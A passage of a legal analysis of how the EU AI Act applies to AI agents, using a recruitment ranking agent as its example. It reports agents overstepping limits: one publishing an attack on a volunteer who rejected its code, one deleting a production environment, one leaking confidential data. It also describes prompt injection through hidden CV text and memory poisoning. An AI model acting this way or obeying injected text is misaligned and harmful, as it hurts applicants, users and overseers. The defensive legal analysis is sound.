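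Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after sale, changes to it or its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant through those changes.

If the agent company adds a tool that saves the ranking as a spreadsheet, compliance is unlikely to suffer, so the change is not substantial even if nobody planned it. A tool that looks up applicants' social media profiles would require a new assessment, because it brings in new personal data, could introduce bias, and was not covered by the accuracy tests. The company could reduce reassessments by assessing a class of tools from the start, such as any calendar that returns only free time slots. It could not do this for an agent that finds its own tools while running. Nannini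 and colleagues describe the assessment of such an agent as a snapshot of a tool catalogue, and the agent may already be using tools outside it.

A new standing instruction can matter as much as a new tool. If the agent company tells the agent to prefer recent experience, the agent may rank parents returning from leave lower, even though no software has changed. If the customer makes a substantial modification, the customer becomes the provider and must carry out the assessment.

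**A swapped or updated model.** In Bisconti and colleagues' results, the unsafe rate varied from 20.5% to 92.9% depending on the model, while the surrounding software stayed the same. Replacing the model will probably affect compliance, and if the change was not planned, it is a substantial modification.

It is less clear whether a company can plan for a model that does not exist yet. The initial assessment could specify the tests and scores a replacement must achieve, and the company could keep the old model running until a new one passes. That is a sensible reading of "foreseen or planned", because the assessment would cover the conditions for the change. But an authority could reply that the company foresaw only that there would be some change. The express allowance in Article 43(4) does not help much, because it is for systems that continue to learn, and replacing a model is not learning.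 Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that it had set no date for them.

Until the guidelines appear, the agent company would be wise to run its full set of tests on every new model and record why it did or did not treat the change as substantial. It should also buy access to a fixed version of the model, because otherwise the model company could change the agent's behaviour without the agent company knowing.

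**Accumulated memory.** An agent with memory can start to behave differently even if nobody changes its software. For example, it might notice that a recruiter keeps rejecting people who live more than an hour away, and begin to rank such applicants lower for every vacancy. Nannini and colleagues do not count what an agent picks up within one session, or looks up in documents, as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. They think an agent that retrains its model on customers' data may need reassessment. They consider the hardest case to be memory that builds up over many sessions and gradually shifts the agent's behaviour.

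The agent company could argue that an agent with lasting memory "continues to learn", so that the allowance in Article 43(4) applies. The company would then have to define in advance what the agent may remember. For example, it could allow letter templates and preferred meeting times, but nothing about applicants or why a recruiter rejected them. It could then test the agent with an empty memory and with a full one. Data protection law also favours this design. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority's guidance of February 2026 calls for agents' memory to be separate for each user and each processing activity, with strict limits on how long it lasts.

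An agent's results can get worse even if the agent itself doesn't change. For example, if applicants start writing their CVs with AI, the differences between CVs that the agent relied on may disappear. Article 3(23) refers to a change to the AI system, so a change in the CVs alone is probably not a substantial modification. The provider must still monitor the agent after sale and correct it if it no longer meets the requirements.

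If the shift comes from memory or an unannounced model update, the system has changed, but it may be impossible to say when. The Commission's Blue Guide offers a test for software under general product law, based on whether an update altered the product's functions or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, whether the risk has changed or increased, and whether someone supplies the modified product. Nannini and colleagues object that this test was designed for separate updates and does not fit a continuous process. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

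### Can an agent that drifts comply?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., April 2026) concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. It argues that the provider must show that the system still behaves as it did when it was assessed. A provider that cannot tell when the agent has departed from that behaviour cannot show that the agent is still accurate and robust, or that people can oversee it effectively. The provider's logs and monitoring after sale also fall short of what the Act requires. The agent therefore does not pass the assessment under Article 43 and may not go on the market.

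One recommendation is that providers store dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the results of the original assessment, and set limits that trigger a review. Without such records, a provider cannot tell real drift from the normal variation of a system that gives slightly different answers each time.

The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to agents whose changes nobody can trace, since these cannot be shown to comply. How many agents are like that depends largely on design. The limited ranking version has a fixed model, three tools and a memory that the company can inspect and erase, so there is little room for it to drift unnoticed.

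The company can also measure drift in such an agent. Suppose the agent failed 1% of test cases at its assessment and the company re-runs 1,000 stored cases every week, so that it expects about ten failures each time. If it sets an alarm at 16 failures, the alarm will go off in fewer than one week in 20 when the failure rate hasn't changed, and in about five weeks out of six when the rate has risen to 2%. Nannini and colleagues themselves cite Rath, who found that drift in systems of several agents was measurable but not steady.

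They soften this conclusion elsewhere in the study, saying that a provider need not have solved these problems before sale but must have addressed them to the degree the requirements demand. This fits the Act better than a flat "cannot". The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a small shift within the company's thresholds does not make the agent unlawful, even if nobody can explain it.

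But stored cases show only how the agent handles those cases. The ranking agent might do well on them every week while its memory at one employer leads it to mark down older applicants. If the agent company cannot see what happens at that employer, good design is not enough. The conclusion is convincing for an open-ended office agent with a long memory and tools that customers can add freely, because its provider can neither describe its normal behaviour in advance nor see most of its use.

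The study is wrong about timing. It describes its conclusion as current law and the essential requirements as already binding, but the duties for Annex III systems had not begun in April 2026. Until December 2027, the high-risk rules do not stop the agent company from selling an agent that drifts. Even after that, a company that wrongly assesses its own agent as compliant can put it on the market, and the mistake may be discovered only if an authority checks.

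Nannini and colleagues turn their analysis into twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the ranking agent.

| Step | What the provider does | The ranking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Establishes whether the product is an AI system and how many systems it contains | One system, if the company does not sell its parts separately |
| 1 | Identifies who is responsible for the underlying model and obtains the documentation | The model company |
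| 2 | Classifies the system and records the reasons | High-risk, under point 4(a) of Annex III |
| 3 | Sets up a quality management system | Follow EN 18286 |
| 4 | Sets up risk management | Decide which actions need a person's approval |
| 5 | Manages the data and checks for bias | Compare results for equally qualified men and women |
| 6 | Builds in logging, transparency and human oversight | Record how the agent reached each ranking |
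| 7 | Protects the system against attacks specific to AI | Leave out the tool that sends email |
| 8 | Checks whether the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, applies | Possibly not, if the agent is only a web service |
| 9 | Lists the agent's outside actions, data, connected systems and affected people, and the other laws they bring in | Data protection law, because CVs contain personal data |
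| 10 | Carries out the conformity assessment, signs the declaration and registers the system | Internal control |
| 11 | Monitors the agent after sale and looks for drift | Re-run stored applications every week |

The procedure is a useful checklist, and most of it still applies after the Omnibus, apart from the dates. But the agent company should start with the inventory of the agent's actions, data and connections, which Nannini and colleagues call the provider's foundational task. They place it at step 9, after the company has classified the agent and designed its safeguards. Without the inventory, the company cannot write a credible exclusion, choose a representative sample for its tests, or decide which later changes it can plan for.

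## Can a system that acts meet the rules on oversight and records?

A conformity assessment covers how a provider built and tested a high-risk system, but several requirements concern its use. The system must keep logs and withstand manipulation, and people must be able to oversee and stop it. The company that uses the system also has duties.

Suppose it is December 2027. The agent company sells its office agent for recruitment among other work, so the employer is the deployer. The recruiter asks the agent to rank 200 applicants, invite the best ten and reject the other 190.

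*Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, identifies five challenges that agents pose and finds the Act's response to each inadequate. It focuses on high-risk agents that run on a model with systemic risk.

| Challenge | Provisions it finds wanting | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Articles 9 and 15 | Accuracy needs a correct answer to compare with; robustness mainly means surviving technical faults |
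| Misuse | Articles 15 and 26 | The listed attacks hit one point in a system, while agents can cause harm through a series of harmless-looking steps |
| Privacy | Articles 10 and 26(9) | Both assume a fixed set of data and a purpose known in advance |
| Equity | Articles 10, 26 and 27 | Checks for unfairness are occasional, and the main one leaves out most private employers |
| Oversight | Articles 14 and 26 | They assume that people can follow an agent as it works and undo what it does |

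According to the study, the GPAI Code of Practice addresses performance and misuse more fully. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. That chapter helps a model company decide whether to release a model, but it is of little use to a recruiter with 200 applications.

### What the log must contain

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the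 match. It sets no minimum for recruitment. *Record-keeping*, an online guide for engineers, also says the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

Under Article 86, if a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as rejecting a job applicant, the deployer must give the affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. An employer can only give this explanation if it has the right records, so Article 86 is the best guide to what the log should contain.

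| The log records | The employer can then tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| The recruiter's request and the job description, word for word | Which criteria the agent received |
| Every file the agent opened, and every file it could not read | Whether it considered the whole application |
| Each use of a tool and the result | Whether it used information from elsewhere |
| The applicant's place in the agent's list and in the final list | Whether a person changed the ranking |
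| Who reviewed the application and when, and when the rejection went out | Whether anyone looked at it first |

The agent could also write a reason beside each name, but that would be weak evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* cites research showing that a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect the reasoning that shaped its behaviour. This problem may be growing. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

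A better method is to run the ranking again with one fact changed. Suppose the top ten applicants get an invitation. If telling the agent that a rejected applicant has a driving licence moves her from 150th place to 8th, the missing licence probably explains the rejection. The employer would need to repeat the run several times, because the agent's answers vary. The log would also have to identify the exact versions of the model, standing instructions and memory, and the agent company would have to keep those versions available. The Act does not clearly require this.

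Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the agent runs on the agent company's servers, the employer may control little of the log. Logs kept for only six months would also be gone by the time an applicant learns in August that something went wrong in January. Keeping everything for years would not solve this, because a log of 200 applications contains a lot of personal data, and data protection law limits how long the employer may hold it.

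### Who reviews 200 rankings?

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the amended text, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Only remote biometric identification requires two people to confirm a result separately, so one recruiter is enough to check a ranking.

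The employer chooses the overseer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, that person needs competence, training, authority and support. A trainee who is not allowed to depart from the agent's list does not qualify, and an experienced recruiter who gets fifteen minutes for the job arguably does not either.

At three minutes per application, a recruiter needs ten hours to read all 200, which cancels much of the benefit of using the agent. Reading only the top ten takes half an hour, but then the recruiter never sees applicants the agent may have wrongly rejected.

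Sampling is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the agent has wrongly rejected ten of the 190. If the recruiter reads 30 of the rejected applications, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 83%, and the work takes 90 minutes. Finding one shows that the ranking is faulty, but the other wrongly rejected applicants stay rejected unless the recruiter reads the remaining applications, which takes another eight hours. The recruiter should also judge the sampled applications before seeing where the agent placed them, since knowing that someone came 170th makes it easier to find fault with their CV.

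*Regulating AI Agents* overstates the gap when it argues that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to implement them. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, and Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If the agent company's instructions require a recruiter to read a sample of rejected applications, an employer that skips this step is not following them. The study is right that much then depends on how demanding the instructions are. Providers that want to sell agents have little reason to require many hours of review.

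### How people supervise agents in practice

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of usage records from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So as they gained experience, many people moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

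That can be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's agent, because faulty code often fails a test and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. The recruiter gets no such signal, because a wrongly rejected applicant looks the same on the screen as a rightly rejected one and seldom complains. The figures also come from the company that makes the agent, and they show how often people intervened but not how many errors they missed. They are still a reason not to rely on approval alone. If a recruiter has to confirm 190 rejections one at a time, they will probably check the later ones less carefully.

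### What "stop" means after 120 rejections

An agent that sends one email per second needs two minutes to send 120 rejections. Suppose that after 50 have gone out, the recruiter notices that the agent put every applicant with a scanned CV at the bottom of the list because it could not read the scans. The recruiter presses the stop button, and the remaining 70 rejections are not sent.

Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", but it does not define the term. For an office agent, it should mean at least that no queued message goes out later and that any agents it has started also stop. The recruiter also needs a list of what the agent has already done, because otherwise nobody knows who the 120 people are.

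Article 14(4)(d) separately requires that the overseer can "disregard, override or reverse the output". The employer cannot unsend an email, but it can write to the 120 applicants and reopen their applications. The decision therefore remains reversible until someone else gets the job or a good applicant accepts an offer elsewhere.

*Regulating AI Agents* questions whether stop buttons and rollbacks suit agents. An automatic stop needs triggers specified in advance, and a rollback needs a clearly defined earlier state to return to. Both may be missing when an agent works in a new situation. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, describe a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer rejected a software contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. Its owner could have deleted the article,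 but that would not have undone its effect on people who had already read it.

They also write that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. In a February 2026 statement, Amazon instead blamed a misconfigured access role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said the disruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

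Amazon has an interest in defending its product, but its explanation leaves the oversight problem in place. If the access role was too broad, the agent had permission to do something nobody had meant to allow, and a stop button would have come too late. Amazon's remedy, a second person's review before access, works before the damage occurs.

The agent company could easily do something similar. If the agent held rejections in an outbox for 24 hours, the recruiter would have time to notice the scanned CVs, and pressing stop would prevent all 190 rejections instead of 70.

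### Instructions hidden in an application

An applicant might add a line to a CV in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to rank this applicant first. The recruiter would not see the line, but the agent would read it. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent is meant to process. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a more serious case, in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details and code.

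Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The applicant is clearly trying to alter the output. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the attacks listed in the article, such as corrupting the training data, are familiar, discrete threats and do not reflect prompt injection. But the list includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes the hidden line quite well, and the general duty is not limited to the listed attacks. The article therefore covers prompt injection, although it gives providers no help in preventing it.

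Their objection is stronger for attacks that unfold over time. A hidden instruction could tell the agent to save a harmless-looking note in its memory, such as a preference for graduates of a particular college. The note could affect rankings months later, though no single step would look like an attack.

Since no one can guarantee that a model will ignore every hidden instruction, the agent company should limit what a successful attack can achieve. A component that reads applications should be unable to send email, browse the web or write to lasting memory. An applicant might then still rank higher, but could not use the agent to obtain the other 199 applications. The provider has to do most of this, because the employer's main duty under the Act is to follow the provider's instructions for use.

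### Accuracy when there is no right answer

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but *Regulating AI Agents* argues that many of an agent's tasks have no correct answer. Its example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

The same is partly true of ranking applicants, as two good recruiters will often disagree about who should come 40th. But many of the agent's mistakes are clear, such as missing a qualification, confusing two people with the same surname or ranking an applicant last without reading their file. The agent company can measure these errors when it tests the agent before sale. It cannot measure whether the ranking picks the best people, because the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

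An agent's results in one workplace may also be a poor guide to its results in another. The study describes an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran a small vending-machine business for a month. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with improved models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The AI chief executive evidently did not protect the system from a new group of people looking for ways to exploit it.

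Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, which suits agents better than a fixed measure of accuracy. But Article 9(3) limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. According to the study, this excludes many of the risks that emerge only at a particular customer, so the employer's own monitoring has to cover them.

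### What the employer itself must do

The employer must monitor the agent according to the instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Pausing one batch of scanned CVs may not be enough. If the agent treats every scan this way, the employer should stop using it for ranking until the agent company fixes the fault.

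An employer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This is an odd requirement for a ranking of applicants, because the employer cannot choose who applies. The sensible reading is that the agent must receive every application in a form it can read, including those that arrive by post or through an agency.

Before using the agent, the employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers, which matters when existing staff apply for promotion. It must also tell all applicants that it is using the agent on them, and a line in the job advertisement would be a simple way to do so. Without this notice, few rejected applicants would know to ask for an explanation.

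Article 26(9) requires the employer to use the provider's information when carrying out a data protection impact assessment. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, these assessments work best when the company keeps revising them, but in practice they assume stable processing that the company can describe in advance. An office agent that reads the staff calendar and general mailbox as well as the applications might connect an internal applicant's medical appointments with a gap in the CV. The study cites a startup's agent that disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider in 2025 and then sent an apology that nobody had approved. The employer can reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate recruitment account with access only to the applications, and assessing that account.

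Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe the people it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm and what they will do if the harm occurs. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do this for almost all Annex III uses. Other private companies must do it only if they use AI to score credit or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A town council that uses the office agent to choose a librarian has to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses it to fill 500 jobs does not.

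That gap is the most convincing part of the study's criticism on equity. The study cites the recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities. A private employer using such a tool today would not have to carry out an assessment under Article 27. The employer's data protection assessment would cover some of the same issues, but the employer does not routinely have to report the results.

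The European Commission published a draft template for the Article 27 assessment on 16 November 2026. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template is a questionnaire developed with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it comes with a note on who must complete it and when. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Under *Article 27*, they may refer to the relevant parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

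*Regulating AI Agents* objects that a periodic assessment does not suit an agent whose behaviour changes. Article 27 partly answers this by requiring deployers to update the assessment when they consider that one of its elements has changed. The town council would have to update it if it let the agent search applicants' social media, for example. But if the agent gradually began to favour younger applicants, that would not lead to an update unless the council noticed.

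Checking for that kind of shift requires data on applicants' age, sex or ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which gives companies a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. According to the study, the provision assumes a company will bring in the data briefly, use them and then remove them. This would be awkward for an employer that wanted to monitor an agent for a whole year.

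### Can careful design meet these requirements?

The best defence of the Act is that these articles mostly prescribe results rather than methods. Article 14 requires effective oversight and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, but neither requires a person to watch each step of an agent's work. Article 14(3) allows the provider to build the oversight measures into the system, leave them to the deployer or combine the two. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats the requirements as adjustable and proposes criteria for matching duties such as oversight and robustness to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

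On this view, the agent company can comply through ordinary engineering. It separates the component that reads applications from the one that sends mail, holds rejections for a day, requires a recruiter to read a sample before release, and logs each step. The recruiter cannot follow the agent's reasoning in real time, but does not need to, because nothing reaches an applicant until a person has had a fair chance to intervene. This defence largely succeeds for recruitment, because a day's delay harms nobody and the agent has only a few ways to affect the outside world.

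This defence works less well for the ranking itself. Permissions and delays control what the agent does, but an unfair ranking is harmful even if the agent is not allowed to send anything. Only a person who reads the rejected applications, or a good test for bias, can detect it. The defence is also weaker if the agent deals directly with other companies' systems, because a message to another firm's agent may have consequences within seconds that no recruiter can reverse.

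Each safeguard also makes the agent less useful to the employer. *Regulating AI Agents* makes this point about oversight in general, since the main attraction of an agent is that it works alone. An employer under pressure to fill posts will be tempted to shorten the delay and shrink the sample. Article 14 requires an outcome but doesn't specify whether reading 30 applications is enough or the employer must read all 190. The draft standard on human oversight may give more guidance, but until it is final, the agent company has to choose a figure, write it into the instructions and be ready to defend it.

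## What do suppliers owe the companies that build agents?

The provider of a high-risk agent is responsible for all of it, including the parts that other companies built. The provider did not train the model, and it may not notice that a supplier has changed a calendar tool until something breaks. The AI Act gives providers three ways to get the information they need from others.

| | Model documentation | Written agreement | Cooperation with a new provider |
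|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII | Article 25(4) | Article 25(2) |
| Who owes it | The company that provides a GPAI model | Suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components or processes, together with the provider | The original provider of an AI system |
| Who benefits | Any company that builds the model into an AI system | The provider of a high-risk system | Whoever has taken over the provider's role |
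| Main exemption | Open-source models without systemic risk | Free and open-source suppliers, except of GPAI models | Original providers that clearly ruled out high-risk use |
| Start | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of infringements that can lead to fines. None of the recitals explains the change.

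### What the model company has to document

The European Commission's *Recital 101* page gives the reason for the documentation duty. One model can be the basis of many products, and the companies that make those products need to understand the model to integrate it and meet their own legal duties.

Article 53(1)(b), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires the model company to keep its documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. The duty does not depend on the risk of the finished product, so the maker of a recipe assistant has the same right to the documentation as the maker of a recruitment agent.

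The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents. Several items would help the agent company with a version that ranks applicants.

| Annex XII item | What the agent company learns from it |
|---|---|
| Tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into | Whether the model company expects its model to be part of recruitment tools |
| Acceptable use policies | Whether it allows that use, and on what conditions |
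| How the model interacts with outside software | How the model calls tools |
| Maximum size of inputs | Whether the model can read all the applications at once |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the company selected them | Where bias might come from |

Even a model's maximum input size can affect applicants. If each application takes up 1,500 tokens, 200 applications take up 300,000. A model that accepts at most 200,000 tokens cannot process them together, so the agent has to compare applicants in batches and merge the results. An applicant's rank may then depend on who else was in the batch.

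Annex XII lists the information that a model company must give to companies that build on its model, and it does not include test results, error rates or known biases. The model company must record its evaluation results for the AI Office and national authorities. But it could complete every item in Annex XII without telling the agent company that the model tends to overlook files in the middle of a long list. The agent company would have a good argument for getting more information, because the list is only a minimum and nobody can understand a model's limitations without knowing how it fails. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and the model company may argue that its test results are among them.

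Until a harmonised standard exists, model companies can rely on the GPAI Code of Practice to show compliance. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) covers documentation for authorities and for companies that build on a model. Signatories may have to take market and technological developments into account to keep the information useful. They also undertake to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

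An agent company that gets no answer from its supplier can turn to the AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

The duty does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose systemic risk. An agent company that builds on such a model has to find out more for itself, but it can examine the model and keep a fixed version.

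### Agreements with suppliers of models, tools and services

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider will receive. These must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. In July 2026 the Omnibus added "AI model" to the article's list of what suppliers provide, making explicit that the article covers models. The earlier text had implied this, because its open-source exemption did not apply to GPAI models.

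In Version A, the agent company is the provider of a high-risk agent, so it needs such an agreement with the model company and with any company whose service it builds in. The makers of an open-source orchestration framework are exempt. The exemption does not cover GPAI models, so Article 25(4) seems to require a company that releases a model without systemic risk under an open licence to sign an agreement with every high-risk provider that downloads it. This is odd because the same company owes no documentation under Article 53.

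The calendar tool is harder to classify because the employer connected it, not the agent company. Article 25(4) covers tools that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, which could include the calendar, but Recital 88 refers to inputs that the provider has incorporated. The recital's version is more workable, since the agent company cannot negotiate with a supplier it did not choose. The company can still state in its instructions which kinds of calendar it has tested.

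*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a second paper for CERRE, examines how Article 25(4) could work and derives recommendations from three typical supply chains. In the chain for agents, several models work together and call outside services, such as search engines, while they run. Schnurr considers written agreements with these services infeasible, because a provider may not know that its service is part of a high-risk system. Most of these services also fall outside the open-source exemption, because they are free to use but do not have an open licence.

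The paper's main proposal is to limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider "concerning that system". Those suppliers would collect whatever they need from their own suppliers and pass it on. Suppose the agent company uses 24 models and tools, each of which depends on three other companies. It would need 24 agreements if information passed along the chain, but 96 if it had to deal with every supplier directly, including some with companies it has never heard of.

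The saving is real, but as Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25(4) is largely silent on what suppliers further up the chain owe one another. If the calendar supplier's own cloud host refuses to answer a question, neither the host nor the agent company has clearly broken the rule.

The words "concerning that system" would also narrow the article considerably. A model company that sells access to thousands of customers on standard terms could argue that none of its contracts concerns a particular recruitment agent. That would be hard to reconcile with the Omnibus, which the EU adopted after the paper appeared and which added models to the article's list. Schnurr partly guards against this by proposing that a supplier remain bound if it markets its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepts such a use.

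### What the agreements should cover

Neither Article 25(4) nor the recitals specify what a supplier has to disclose, so Schnurr proposes categories of disclosure for several of the high-risk requirements. The examples in the right-hand column apply these categories to a ranking agent.

| Requirement | What suppliers could share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended purpose, risks found, tests and safeguards | Whether the model company tested how the model treats applicants of different ages |
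| Data (Article 10) | Type and quality of the data, bias checks, known gaps | Which languages the training data cover poorly |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Performance, causes of poor results, vulnerabilities | Whether scanned documents increase the error rate |
| Records (Article 12) | Which logs the supplier keeps, and access to them | Which version of the model handled a request |
| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Updates, new risks, incidents at other customers | A warning that another employer's agent skipped files |

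The last row matters most for agents that depend on services outside the provider's control. A provider cannot ask about a model update it has not heard of, so the paper recommends agreements that require suppliers both to answer requests and to send notices unprompted. Article 73 requires providers to investigate serious incidents but does not require suppliers to help them, so any obligation to help has to come from the agreement.

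Schnurr suggests that suppliers disclose information they do not want to give their customers, such as details of security weaknesses, to an authority or an independent firm that checks it in confidence. The Act does not currently provide for this, because the supplier's duty is to enable the provider to comply. The agent company would rely on someone else's assurance, but that may be better than nothing if the supplier would otherwise refuse.

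The new fines may not apply to every supplier. They cover "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A model company is a provider, so an authority could fine it. A company that sells an ordinary calendar without any AI is probably neither a provider nor an operator. But the agent company that failed to get an agreement from the calendar company could still be in breach.

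### When the employer becomes the provider

The employer is in the weakest position if it takes over the provider's role. Article 25(2) normally helps a new provider, and the Digital Omnibus made the duty more specific. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the original provider's help must include, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
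- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The duty does not apply at all if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. An employer that becomes the provider of the Version C agent therefore has to complete a conformity assessment without any of the three items.

The exception means that a company that deliberately stayed out of recruitment doesn't have to support customers that ignore its instructions. But its effect on applicants is perverse, because a vendor that foresaw the danger and warned against it doesn't have to help the employer make the ranking safer, while a vendor that said nothing about high-risk uses does.

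A lawyer for the employer could try several other arguments:

- **Model documentation.** The employer could ask the model company for the Annex XII documents, since its AI system now contains the model. But Article 53 benefits companies that "intend to integrate" a model, and the employer bought a finished agent. The documents would also tell it nothing about the agent company's instructions, tools or tests.
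- **A written agreement.** Article 25(4) covers suppliers of AI systems and has no exception for excluded uses. But the office agent is not a part of the employer's high-risk system. It is the system. If Article 25(4) applied here, the exception in Article 25(2) would also be pointless. Schnurr would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses under both provisions.
- **The wording of the exception.** It provides that "this paragraph shall not apply", and the same paragraph also ends the original provider's role. Read literally, the agent company would therefore remain a provider alongside the employer. That is unlikely to persuade a court, because the rest of the sentence deals only with cooperation and documentation.
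- **Recital 85.** It calls on providers of general-purpose AI systems to cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems, whether or not their own systems are high-risk. But it applies only "unless provided otherwise", and Article 25(2) provides otherwise.

Data protection law gives the employer a firmer but narrower right. If the agent company handles the applications on the employer's behalf, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to help with data protection impact assessments and to allow audits. An exclusion in the AI Act documents does not remove those duties. The employer could use them to learn where applications are stored and who can read them, but probably not how often the agent ranks people wrongly.

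The employer could also test the agent from the outside, for example by submitting invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This would produce useful evidence of bias, but the technical documentation must also describe how the system was designed and developed, which outside testing cannot reveal.

The employer's case is stronger if the agent company knows that the employer uses the agent to rank applicants, perhaps because recruiters send it support requests about the rankings. Schnurr's proposal on awareness and acceptance is about Article 25(4), and Article 25(2) has no test of either. But an authority could reasonably doubt that the agent company has "clearly specified" a limit if its support staff help customers exceed it.

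### What agent companies publish

An employer without a right to information has to rely largely on what the agent company makes public. The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which academic researchers documented 30 prominent agents, suggests that companies often publish little. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

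Nannini and colleagues cite this index for their figure of fewer than 10% for external safety evaluations. That figure comes from the first edition, which covered 67 systems. In the newer edition, the share is up to 23%, or seven of 30 agents, but the two editions selected agents differently, so the increase does not prove that developers have become more open.

The index also cannot show what companies tell customers privately. Under a confidentiality agreement, a large bank may receive test reports that a firm with 40 employees would never see. Article 25 could matter most for smaller customers, as long as they buy a product for a use its vendor accepts.

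### Extra duties for the strongest models

Article 55 of the Act places further duties on companies whose GPAI models pose systemic risk. They must evaluate their models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The European Commission can place a model in this class even if its training took less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and the Commission writes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A model could therefore come under Article 55 because it works well as an agent. The tool-use criterion is slightly awkward because the model's maker decides how well the model uses tools, but the agent company or its customer decides which tools it gets.

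The Code's safety and security chapter sets out how signatories can meet these duties. The passages that the European Commission cites on agents cover three subjects:

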